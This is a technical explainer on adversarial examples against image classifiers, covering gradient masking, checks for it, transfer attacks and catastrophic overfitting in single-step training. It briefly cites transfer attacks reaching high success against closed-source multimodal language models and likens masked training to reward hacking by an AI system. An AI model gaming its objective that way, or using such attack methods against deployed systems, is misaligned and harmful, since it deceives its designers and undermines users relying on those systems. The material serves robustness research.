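When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples instead, its accuracy was 88.7% under FGSM at 8 levels but 76.6% on clean images. The attack made the images easier for the network to classify. A true worst case can't be easier than the clean image, because the attacker is free to leave the image unchanged.

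Some networks resist a single step because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A linear classifier with two classes and weights w shows how it can happen. The loss gradient points along −w for images of the positive class and along +w for images of the negative class, so FGSM adds −ε · sign(w) to every positive image and +ε · sign(w) to every negative one. A network that learned to recognise this pattern could classify the image correctly without using its original content. In a deep network the pattern varies between images, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single-step perturbation is still simple and predictable enough for the network to recognise.

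A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. An older MNIST network trained on FGSM examples leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attacker took many steps, presumably because many steps produce more varied perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the gradient for the label that the network predicts. Label leaking can't explain the gap between 73.9% and 1.5%, since a step towards the least likely class never uses the true label.

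### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed an explanation for that gap in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training with FGSM chooses the weights θ to solve

minimise over θ: the average over images (x, y) of L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)), y)

The weights appear twice in this formula. They determine the loss on the attacked image, but they also determine which attacked image FGSM produces. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore bring the training loss close to zero in two ways:

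- It can become robust, so that no perturbation in the box causes a high loss.
- It can make the straight-line prediction so inaccurate that FGSM lands on a harmless image, while other perturbations in the box still cause a high loss.

The training loss is the same in both cases, so the objective does not favour the robust network. Tramèr and colleagues compare the masked solution to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

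The two-pixel example used to explain PGD can illustrate this. Suppose training can adjust a number a in the loss

L(u, v) = u + 0.5v − a·uv

The gradient at the original image is (1, 0.5) for every value of a, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 1.5 − a. The loss at the corner (1, −1) is 0.5 + a.

| a | Loss after FGSM | Highest loss in the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
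| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −3.5 | 5.5 |

Raising a from 0 to 0.5 makes this small network more robust. Beyond 0.5, raising a lowers the FGSM loss but increases the worst-case loss by the same amount. Training on the FGSM loss alone would keep raising a. In real single-step training, the network can switch suddenly to the masked solution, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Evidence that training weakens the attack

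Tramèr and colleagues tested this explanation on the Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks. One step towards the least likely class reached 19% of an iterated attack's loss on an ordinary network but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was also lower on the adversarially trained network, at 0.02 compared with 0.13.

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the trained network's loss, they found that it curved sharply close to the original image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the rest of the box. A flat loss around the image would also make a single step ineffective, but this loss was not flat. Its gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

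The trained network's perturbations were also weak against other networks. On an undefended Inception v4 network, single-step perturbations caused a 39.2% error rate when computed from the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% when computed from the trained one. If training had only made the network withstand strong perturbations, its gradients should still have produced perturbations that fooled undefended networks. The trained network itself misclassified 26.6% of images attacked with its own gradient and 36.3% of those attacked with Inception v4's, so even an attacker with full access to it did better using Inception v4's gradient.

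A random step before the gradient step restored much of the attack's strength. The attacker first moves every value up or down by ε/2 at random, then computes one gradient at the new image and moves every value by another ε/2. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16 levels:

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
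| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, a first step in a random direction worked better than one along the gradient at the original image. The effect was not this extreme on the trained Inception-ResNet, where two gradient steps still worked better than the version with a random first step.

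The two-pixel example with a = 2 behaves similarly. Plain FGSM ends with a loss of −0.5. If u and v each first move by 0.5 in a random direction, the four equally likely starting points lead to losses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, an average of 1.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem in their experiments. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under the randomised single-step attack but 18.0% under PGD-20.

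### Training on other networks' examples

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, which they called ensemble adversarial training, was to compute some of the attacks on training images from the gradients of other networks. These networks were trained beforehand and then left unchanged. Each batch is attacked using either the network in training or one of the fixed networks. The network in training can weaken attacks computed from its own gradient, but it can't affect those computed from the fixed networks.

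This reduced the masking. The single-step attack now reached 13% to 18% of the iterated attack's loss on Inception v3, up from 7%, and two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step. The networks also better withstood perturbations made on networks not used in their training. Under the strongest of these attacks, Inception-ResNet v2 had an error rate of 27.0%, down from 34.5% with ordinary single-step training. Its error rate on clean images was 20.2%.

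The method gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access. Tramèr and colleagues found that the iterated and random-step attacks caused about as many errors as on networks given ordinary single-step training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an ensemble-trained ImageNet network had 1.3% accuracy under full-access attacks of up to 10 steps, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. The fixed networks supply only a few training perturbations for each image, and an attacker with full access can search the rest of the allowed perturbations.

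### Adversarial logit pairing

Gradient masking can also defeat multi-step attacks if they are too short or start from too few points. Kannan and colleagues proposed a defence that adds a penalty to adversarial training:

λ × (the squared distance between the class scores for the clean image and for the attacked image)

Adversarial logit pairing is named after logits, another term for class scores. Its penalty encourages the network to give nearly the same scores to both versions of an image. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training with PGD. Their longest attack had 10 steps.

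In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell considerably when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, it fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's. The attack took more steps to succeed, but the defence had not made the network more robust.

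Kannan and colleagues said that their published figure came from models they had not released, so the drop from 27.9% to 0.6% doesn't compare two attacks on a single network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also tested logit squeezing, a method from Kannan and colleagues' paper that penalises large class scores and takes less computation because it needs no attacked images during training.

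| Network | Short attack | Longer attack | Longer attack with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the short attack took 40 steps of ε/30, and the longer one took 200 steps of about 0.65ε, first from one random starting point and then from 10,000. On Tiny ImageNet, the short attack took 10 steps of ε/8, and the longer one took 400 steps of ε/4, first from one starting point and then from 100.

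Restarts matter far more on a masked network. On MNIST, they lowered the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network by 34 points and that of the adversarially trained network by less than 5. With a related defence, Mosbach and colleagues found images on which the attack raised the loss enough only from a good starting point. The full MNIST attack required two million gradient computations per image.

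The ranking also reversed on Tiny ImageNet, where logit pairing was 6.3 points ahead of adversarial training under the short attack and 12.7 points behind under the strongest one.

In some tests, logit pairing did as well as adversarial training or better. On MNIST, a network trained with the pairing penalty but no other adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, at twice the usual perturbation budget, a similar network kept 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the networks were really more robust or their loss surfaces were still too difficult for the attack.

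### Ordinary networks can also mislead short attacks

No special defence is necessary for a weak attack to overestimate robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three superficial reasons why attacks fail on conventionally trained networks:

- **A loss close to zero.** This is the same rounding problem as in the CIFAR-10 defence with very large class scores. The attacker can get a usable gradient by targeting the second most likely class.
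- **Units that switch on or off.** A ReLU unit with an output of zero contributes nothing to the gradient, but the perturbation may switch it on. On one small CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function during the backward pass partly corrects for this.
- **A need for more steps.** Some training settings make the straight-line prediction less accurate without making the network robust.

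Correcting for the first two problems lowered a Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy under FGSM from 19.78% to 2.88%. The corrections usually had less effect on multi-step attacks, though they lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.07%.

Lee and Chandrakasan used excessive weight decay to demonstrate the third problem. Weight decay penalises large weights, and they strengthened the penalty as training went on. After five PGD steps, accuracy was 7.11% for the network with this penalty and 0.12% for one without it. After 100 steps, the penalised network's accuracy was below 0.1%.

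These errors can distort research on what makes networks robust. In one comparison, a network 16 times wider than another appeared to be 10.14 points more robust under PGD, but correcting the attack reduced the difference to 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network's measured robustness changed little, from 65.58% to 64.82%.

### Checks for gradient masking

Some defences mask the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some used operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

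Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking, and Carlini and colleagues included similar tests in a longer checklist. The main checks are:

- An iterated attack should succeed more often than a single-step attack.
- A larger budget should never help the defender.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing or below.
- An attacker with full access should do better than one who can't compute the network's gradient.
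- Random sampling should not find failures that the gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps should not noticeably increase attack success.

The ImageNet network trained by Kurakin and colleagues fails the budget check under the single-step attack, since its accuracy rose from 73.5% at 2 levels to 74.5% at 8. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) describes a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. As the FGSM budget grew, average loss rose steadily on a PGD-trained network but not on an FGSM-trained one. A failed check means the attack is flawed, but the cause need not be a defence, since even the ordinary ImageNet network had higher accuracy at 16 levels than at 8 under the single-step attack.

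The same single-step-trained network easily passes the first check because the iterated attack is far stronger than the single-step attack. That check detects masking that causes multi-step attacks to get stuck. Masking that affects only single-step attacks produces an unusually large gap between the two attacks.

The logit-squeezing network on MNIST fails the check on gradient-free attacks. An attack that estimated slopes from the network's outputs left 54.1% accuracy, while 40 steps of PGD left 70.6%. The gradient-free attack also lowered accuracy more than PGD on the adversarially trained network, but by only 2.3 points. Such a small difference may just mean that PGD ran for too few steps.

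Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. For example, *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that its defence shows none of the five warning signs. Accuracy was 76.31% after one PGD step, 43.65% after 20, and 0% at a budget of 64/255. It was 59.17% against perturbations made on a different network. The random search found no failures, but it covered only 100 points per image, whereas Carlini and colleagues recommend a few hundred thousand.

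*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that passed all five checks but still depended on masking. The defence adds random noise inside the network, so the gradient changes each time it is computed. An attacker who averages the gradient over many random draws gets a more reliable direction, and this attack removed most of the apparent robustness. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

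### PGD can be misled too

A network can pass the usual checks and still mislead a long PGD attack with restarts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe one cause in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is the sum of two parts:

∇(highest wrong score) + ∇(−correct score)

If one part of the gradient is much larger than the other, it determines the direction of the attack, even when following the smaller part would succeed. Suppose an image consists of a single number. Increasing it lowers the correct class's score quickly at first, but never enough to change the label. Decreasing it raises a wrong class's score slowly at first, but eventually enough to change the label. The combined gradient at the original image favors the faster change, so the attacker increases the number and the attack fails.

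Ma and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 defence called adversarial interpolation training had 73.05% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, but 36.46% under AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training had 45.32% and 44.45% respectively, so it was the stronger defence under AutoAttack despite its much lower accuracy under PGD.

Label smoothing is one suspected common cause. It trains the network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to shrink the gradients of those classes' scores. An otherwise ordinary network trained with strong label smoothing had 10.86% accuracy under PGD, although its true robust accuracy was zero. Adding label smoothing to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%.

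Ma and colleagues split each 100-step run into two stages to avoid the imbalance. For the first 20 steps, the attacker raises the highest score among the wrong classes or lowers the score of the correct class, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full Carlini–Wagner loss. This attack reduced the accuracy of the interpolation-based defence to 45.07%, 28 points lower than PGD did. It also removed the apparent benefit of label smoothing, as the adversarially trained network was 44.70% accurate without smoothing and 44.54% accurate with it.

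## Do multi-step attacks also work better on a network the attacker cannot see?

Often they don't. An attacker who cannot compute the target network's gradient can attack a different network, the source, and show the resulting image to the target. If the image also fools the target, the attack has transferred. Extra steps of plain iteration make an image better at fooling the source but usually worse at fooling the target. Multi-step attacks transfer better than a single step once the attacker adds momentum, varies the image between steps or attacks several source networks at once.

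### Two ways to count transfers

Kurakin and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images to fool one Inception v3 network, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels, then tested them on a second network with the same design but different random starting weights. Of the FGSM images that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterated attack towards the least likely class. Across all 1,000 images, the second network's error rates were 52%, 51% and 32%, respectively.

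The filtered figure, called the transfer rate, leaves out images that the source mislabels without any attack, about 22% of the total. It also leaves out images on which the attack failed against the source. Subtracting the 22% from the source's error rates (65%, 78% and 100%) gives a rough count of the images that remain:

| Attack | Images that newly fooled the source | Share of those that fooled the target | Images that newly fooled both | Target's error on all images |
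|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | about 43% | 56% | about 24% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | about 56% | 46% | about 26% | 51% |
| Iterated, least likely class | about 78% | 13% | about 10% | 32% |

FGSM has the higher transfer rate, but the basic iterative method fooled both networks on slightly more images. The transfer rate is the share of an attack's successes on the first network that also fool the second, and FGSM had fewer successes on the first. Those were probably the easier images, which a second network is also more likely to get wrong. The basic iterative method also succeeded on harder images where FGSM failed, and these lower its transfer rate.

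The 32% error rate for the least-likely-class attack overstates the attack's effect. About 22 points of it are mistakes the classifier makes without any attack, so the attack added only about 10 points.

Transfer rate is the better measure for an attacker who tests each altered image on the source network and uses only those that fool it, while error rate is better for one who uses every altered image. Kurakin and colleagues tested 12 pairings of four Inception networks, and FGSM beat the basic iterative method in all of them on both measures. Its average lead was 15 points in transfer rate but less than 5 in error rate.

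Dong and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing 1,000 images that every network in their study classified correctly, then counting successes over all of them. FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled three other ordinary networks 25% to 28% of the time. Examples made with ten plain steps fooled them 16% to 23% of the time. Even with both problems avoided, the single step did better in ten of the 12 pairings of ordinary networks.

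### Fitting the source network

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source network's weights. Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a network, with the source networks as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. In this analogy, running many attack steps against one source network is like training for a long time on a single example.

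The two-pixel example used to explain PGD can show the effect. Suppose the source network's loss is u + 0.5v − 2uv, as before, and the target network's loss is u + 0.5v. Both losses have the same separate terms for each pixel, but only the source's loss includes an interaction between the pixels.

| Attack on the source | Final point | Source's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
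| PGD, 1 step | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| PGD, 2 steps | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PGD, 3 steps | (1, −0.4) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| PGD, 4 steps | (1, −0.8) | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| PGD, 5 steps | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each PGD step raises the loss on the source network. The target's loss also rises at first, but then falls as the attack exploits an interaction that the target does not have. FGSM fails on the source but happens to reach the corner of the allowed perturbation region where the target's loss is highest.

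If the target's loss is instead u + 0.5v − a·uv, as in the gradient-masking example, the refined perturbation raises it more than FGSM's does when a is above 0.5, which means the target's interaction term is more than a quarter as large as the source's.

The same condition holds for each small step on a real network. Let g be the source's gradient and h the target's gradient at the current image. A step of α · sign(g) changes the target's loss by approximately

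α × (the sum of |h_i| where g_i and h_i have the same sign − the sum of |h_i| where their signs differ)

More steps strengthen the attack on the source network, because the attacker is optimising that network's loss. They help against the target network only to the extent that the two networks respond similarly to changes in the pixels that most affect the target.

Plain iteration may also transfer poorly because it makes smaller changes to the image. Dong and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, so a value reached the edge of the box only if every step moved it in the same direction. A value that moved up seven times and down three times ended only 0.4ε from its original brightness, whereas FGSM moved every value by the full ε. Dong and colleagues note that larger perturbations may transfer better.

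Their experiment with several source networks suggests that size is not the whole explanation. They averaged the class scores of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the images on a fourth. The table compares this with attacks made on Inception v3 alone:

| Target | Source | One step | 10 plain steps | 10 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
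| Inception v4 | Three networks | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Three networks | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Three networks | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

With three source networks, ten plain steps beat one step on every target, even though the ten steps still added up to only ε. A perturbation that raises the loss of all three networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them, so more of the gain from the extra steps carries over to a fourth network.

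### Why momentum helps

With momentum, ten-step attacks worked better than one-step attacks on unseen networks, even when they were computed on a single source network. Momentum keeps a running total of gradients, in which directions that persist from step to step build up and directions that keep reversing mostly cancel out. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

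When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, plain iterative attacks gradually transferred less well, but attacks with momentum kept transferring well. They think the reversing directions of plain iteration easily trap the image in small regions where only the source model makes a mistake, and that a steadier direction can carry it past them. Steadier steps also leave more pixel values near the perturbation limit, so part of momentum's benefit may come from larger perturbations.

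### Does one step still transfer better?

The inversion still appears in recent tests of plain iteration. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps in attacks made on a ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3, at a budget of 16/255. Success peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with 20. The second step helped, as in the two-pixel example, but further steps undid the gain. With two steps of ε/2, any value whose gradient changes sign returns to its original brightness, so the most successful setting did not change every value by the full ε.

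Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks on the same source and at the same budget. The table gives success rates on the source, on average over seven other undefended networks, and on the hardest of the seven, a vision transformer:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Average of seven others | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
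| FGSM, 1 step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| Plain iteration, 10 steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| Momentum with random resizing, 10 steps | 98.7% | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| OPS, 10 steps | 99.8% | 96.5% | 90.6% |

The one-step attack worked better than the plain ten-step attack on all seven networks, but adding momentum to the ten-step attack reversed the order on every one. Random resizing changes the image's size and adds padding before the attacker computes each gradient. This favours perturbations that still work after small alterations to the image over those that work only at one exact alignment of the pixels.

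OPS takes the idea much further by summing, at each step, the gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Its ten steps therefore require far more than ten gradients, and its result shows what extra computation can achieve when it is used to vary the gradients rather than to run more plain steps.

The number of steps made almost no difference against an adversarially trained target in the same benchmark. The success rate was 40.0% for one step, 39.7% for ten plain steps and 40.6% with momentum. These rates include images that the target mislabels without an attack, and these may account for much of the 40%.

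An attack that works well on the source network does not necessarily transfer well. In tests by Tao, Dai and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled the source network, a ResNet-50, on 99.5% of images, but it transferred less well to all six other networks than a plain ten-step attack did. On Inception v3, for example, AutoAttack succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the ten-step attack.

Tao, Dai and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the fixed size of signed steps, which keeps the attack moving back and forth near a maximum. They replaced the sign with a multiplier on each pixel's accumulated gradient that can never grow during the run. With ten steps and momentum, this raised success on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, and success varied less with the number of steps. They also chose a larger basic step size than the usual ε/10, and larger steps improved transfer in their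 own tests, so the new multiplier may not explain the whole improvement.

### Reaching a chosen label

Attackers who want the target to give one particular wrong label need many more steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that earlier studies had stopped such attacks too soon, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They combined momentum, random resizing and a smoothing of the gradient that imitates small shifts of the image. The table shows how often images made on a ResNet-50 received the chosen label from another network:

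| Target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The logit loss is −z_t, where z_t is the source model's score for the chosen class t, so its derivative with respect to z_t is always −1. For cross-entropy towards the same class, the derivative is p_t − 1, where p_t is the source's probability for t. This approaches zero as p_t approaches 1, even though the target model may still give t a low probability. With the logit loss, later steps keep increasing z_t.

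Random resizing was the most important of the three additions. Used alone, it gave substantial transfer to the chosen label, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Zhao and colleagues reason that momentum steadies the attack's direction but does not aim it more accurately at a particular class.

Removing the limit on the perturbation produced images with recognisable features of the chosen class. This suggests that getting a network to give a chosen label depends on features that many networks learn, which would explain why taking many steps can help here. How far the networks agree still limits success. Even after 300 steps with the logit loss, Inception v3 gave the chosen label less than 10% of the time.

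### When to stop

*SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate attacks on unseen networks, found that more steps improved most of the transfer attacks it tested, but that the attacker cannot know the best number in advance. Without access to the target, the attacker cannot test intermediate images on it to see when further steps start to make the attack less effective.

The best number of steps depends on the attack method and the target network. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that taking more steps did not improve three attacks that accumulate gradients. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested an attack that combines momentum with random resizing and smoothing. On undefended networks, its success rate was an average of 6.9% higher with 50 steps than with 10.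 On defended networks, its success rate first rose and then fell as the number of steps increased.

Large commercial systems that take both pictures and text show a similar limit. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), average success against six of them rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, but was no higher with 400 steps (82.5%) or 500 (84.5%).

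## What is catastrophic overfitting, and why does it happen?

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. The network first becomes fairly robust, then loses nearly all of that robustness within about one epoch (one pass through the training images), while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. The immediate cause, which is well established, is that the loss around the images stops being close to linear, so a single gradient no longer leads to damaging perturbations. The reason the network becomes so non-linear is less certain, but the best experimental evidence points to the way it combines different features of the images.

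### A collapse that depends on small choices

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the event its name. They trained a small residual network, PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several attacks, and tested each result with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
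| Random start, then a step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, then a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, then a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A random start prevented the collapse, but too large a step brought it back. Some learning rate schedules and epoch counts also made collapse more likely. Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse preserved some robustness, but it left the network only partly trained, with clean accuracy 14 points lower.

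Overfitting usually means that a network does much better on its training images than on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the single-step attack used in training, so its accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, falls to zero even on the training images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe a similar run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 of 30, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so the single-step attack was almost as strong as the multi-step one, and training against it had produced real robustness.

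### The collapse in steps of 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. These are the measurements on either side of it:

| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
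|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the training attack was no more aligned with PGD than a random direction would be. The steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches, based on checkpoints taken every 25 batches.

The images failed at different times. Of the 1,000 validation images, the network had classified some robustly, and 16% of those failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The images that failed early tended to start with smaller margins (the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score). In a second, independently trained network, the images failed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

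After the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten steps defeated the network, so three steps may be too few to detect the collapse during training. The check can still be quick, since Wong and colleagues had detected the collapse in their own runs with five PGD steps on a single batch.

### Why the training loss does not reveal the collapse

The collapsed network has reached the masked solution that Tramèr and colleagues described. The training attack now produces nearly harmless images, so the network is effectively training on clean ones and rarely recovers by itself.

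During catastrophic overfitting, training accuracy on both clean and attacked images holds steady or improves. The loss permits this outcome, but that does not explain why the network first becomes robust and then loses its robustness so abruptly.

### Random starts: variety or length?

Wong and colleagues suggested that plain FGSM perturbations are too uniform, so the network might become robust only to changes of exactly ε. A random start also produces changes of every size below ε.

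Two experiments contradict this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD but moved every value of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε, and got 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, limited a random-start attack to four possible changes, ±ε and ±ε/2. Training against it gave 42.72% robust accuracy, compared with 42.69% for the usual random start.

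Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes the straight-line prediction more accurate. For a step size α and a budget ε, they derived the root-mean-square change per value:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start, a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255, FGSM changes pixel values by a root-mean-square average of 7.1/255, while plain FGSM changes every value by 8/255. If the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, a shorter step without randomness should work equally well. In one test of training with early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35% with FGSM steps of 7/255, 45.60% with the random start, and 36.35% with full steps of 8/255.

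Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stretched random-start perturbations to the same Euclidean length as FGSM's. At a budget of 8/255, training collapsed when the step before stretching was ε but not when it was 0.75ε. The two kinds of perturbation differed only in direction, and the safer ones lay closer to the random start.

In another test, they computed the gradient at one random point but took the step from a different one. The perturbations were as varied and about as long as before, yet training collapsed, and it collapsed earlier when the two points were further apart. The distance from the point where the attacker computes the gradient to the final image can explain this, because the straight-line prediction has to hold over that distance. With a step size and budget of 8/255, the root-mean-square distance is 6.5/255 for an ordinary random start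 and 8/255 when the two random points are unrelated, the same as for plain FGSM.

Even this distance does not explain every case. In the 200-epoch runs by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, plain FGSM training collapsed with steps of only 6/255. A random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. In the 30-epoch runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, however, their random-start run collapsed after three epochs and their plain run did not, though they did not repeat those runs.

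### Loss of local linearity

The gradient alignment of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which catastrophic overfitting occurred. The gradient at an image had become almost perpendicular to the gradient at a random point in the box around it.

The same drop occurred in a much simpler network, with a single layer of four filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. After the drop, one of the four resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges and strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, its output was negative almost everywhere, so most of the ReLU units behind it were off, but adding a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

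For a single filter whose outgoing weights are all equal in size, gradient alignment depends only on which units are on:

alignment = (units on at both points) / √(units on at the first × units on at the second)

Suppose that 4 of 100 units are on for the clean image, 49 are on for the noisy one, and 2 are on for both. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the noisy filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse, so one filter caused most of the non-linearity in this tiny network. They could not find such a filter in the ResNet-18. Similarly, when Pan took a deep network and restored the most-changed weight tensors to their earlier values, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

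Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment during training prevented the collapse, even at a budget of 32/255. This makes the loss of linearity a necessary step in the collapse rather than a side effect. But explaining the collapse by this loss comes close to restating it, because a single-step attack can only fail badly where the straight-line prediction is wrong. Something during training must destroy the alignment, since the untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that very large random networks with one convolutional layer have an alignment of at least 0.5.

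### Distorted boundaries and epsilon overfitting

One suggested cause of catastrophic overfitting is that FGSM training uses only maximum-size perturbations (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*). The loss then leaves out the smaller perturbations on the line between the original and the attacked image, so the boundary between classes can bend across that line. After a collapse, a perturbation too small to fool a robust network can fool the classifier, while the full-size version fails.

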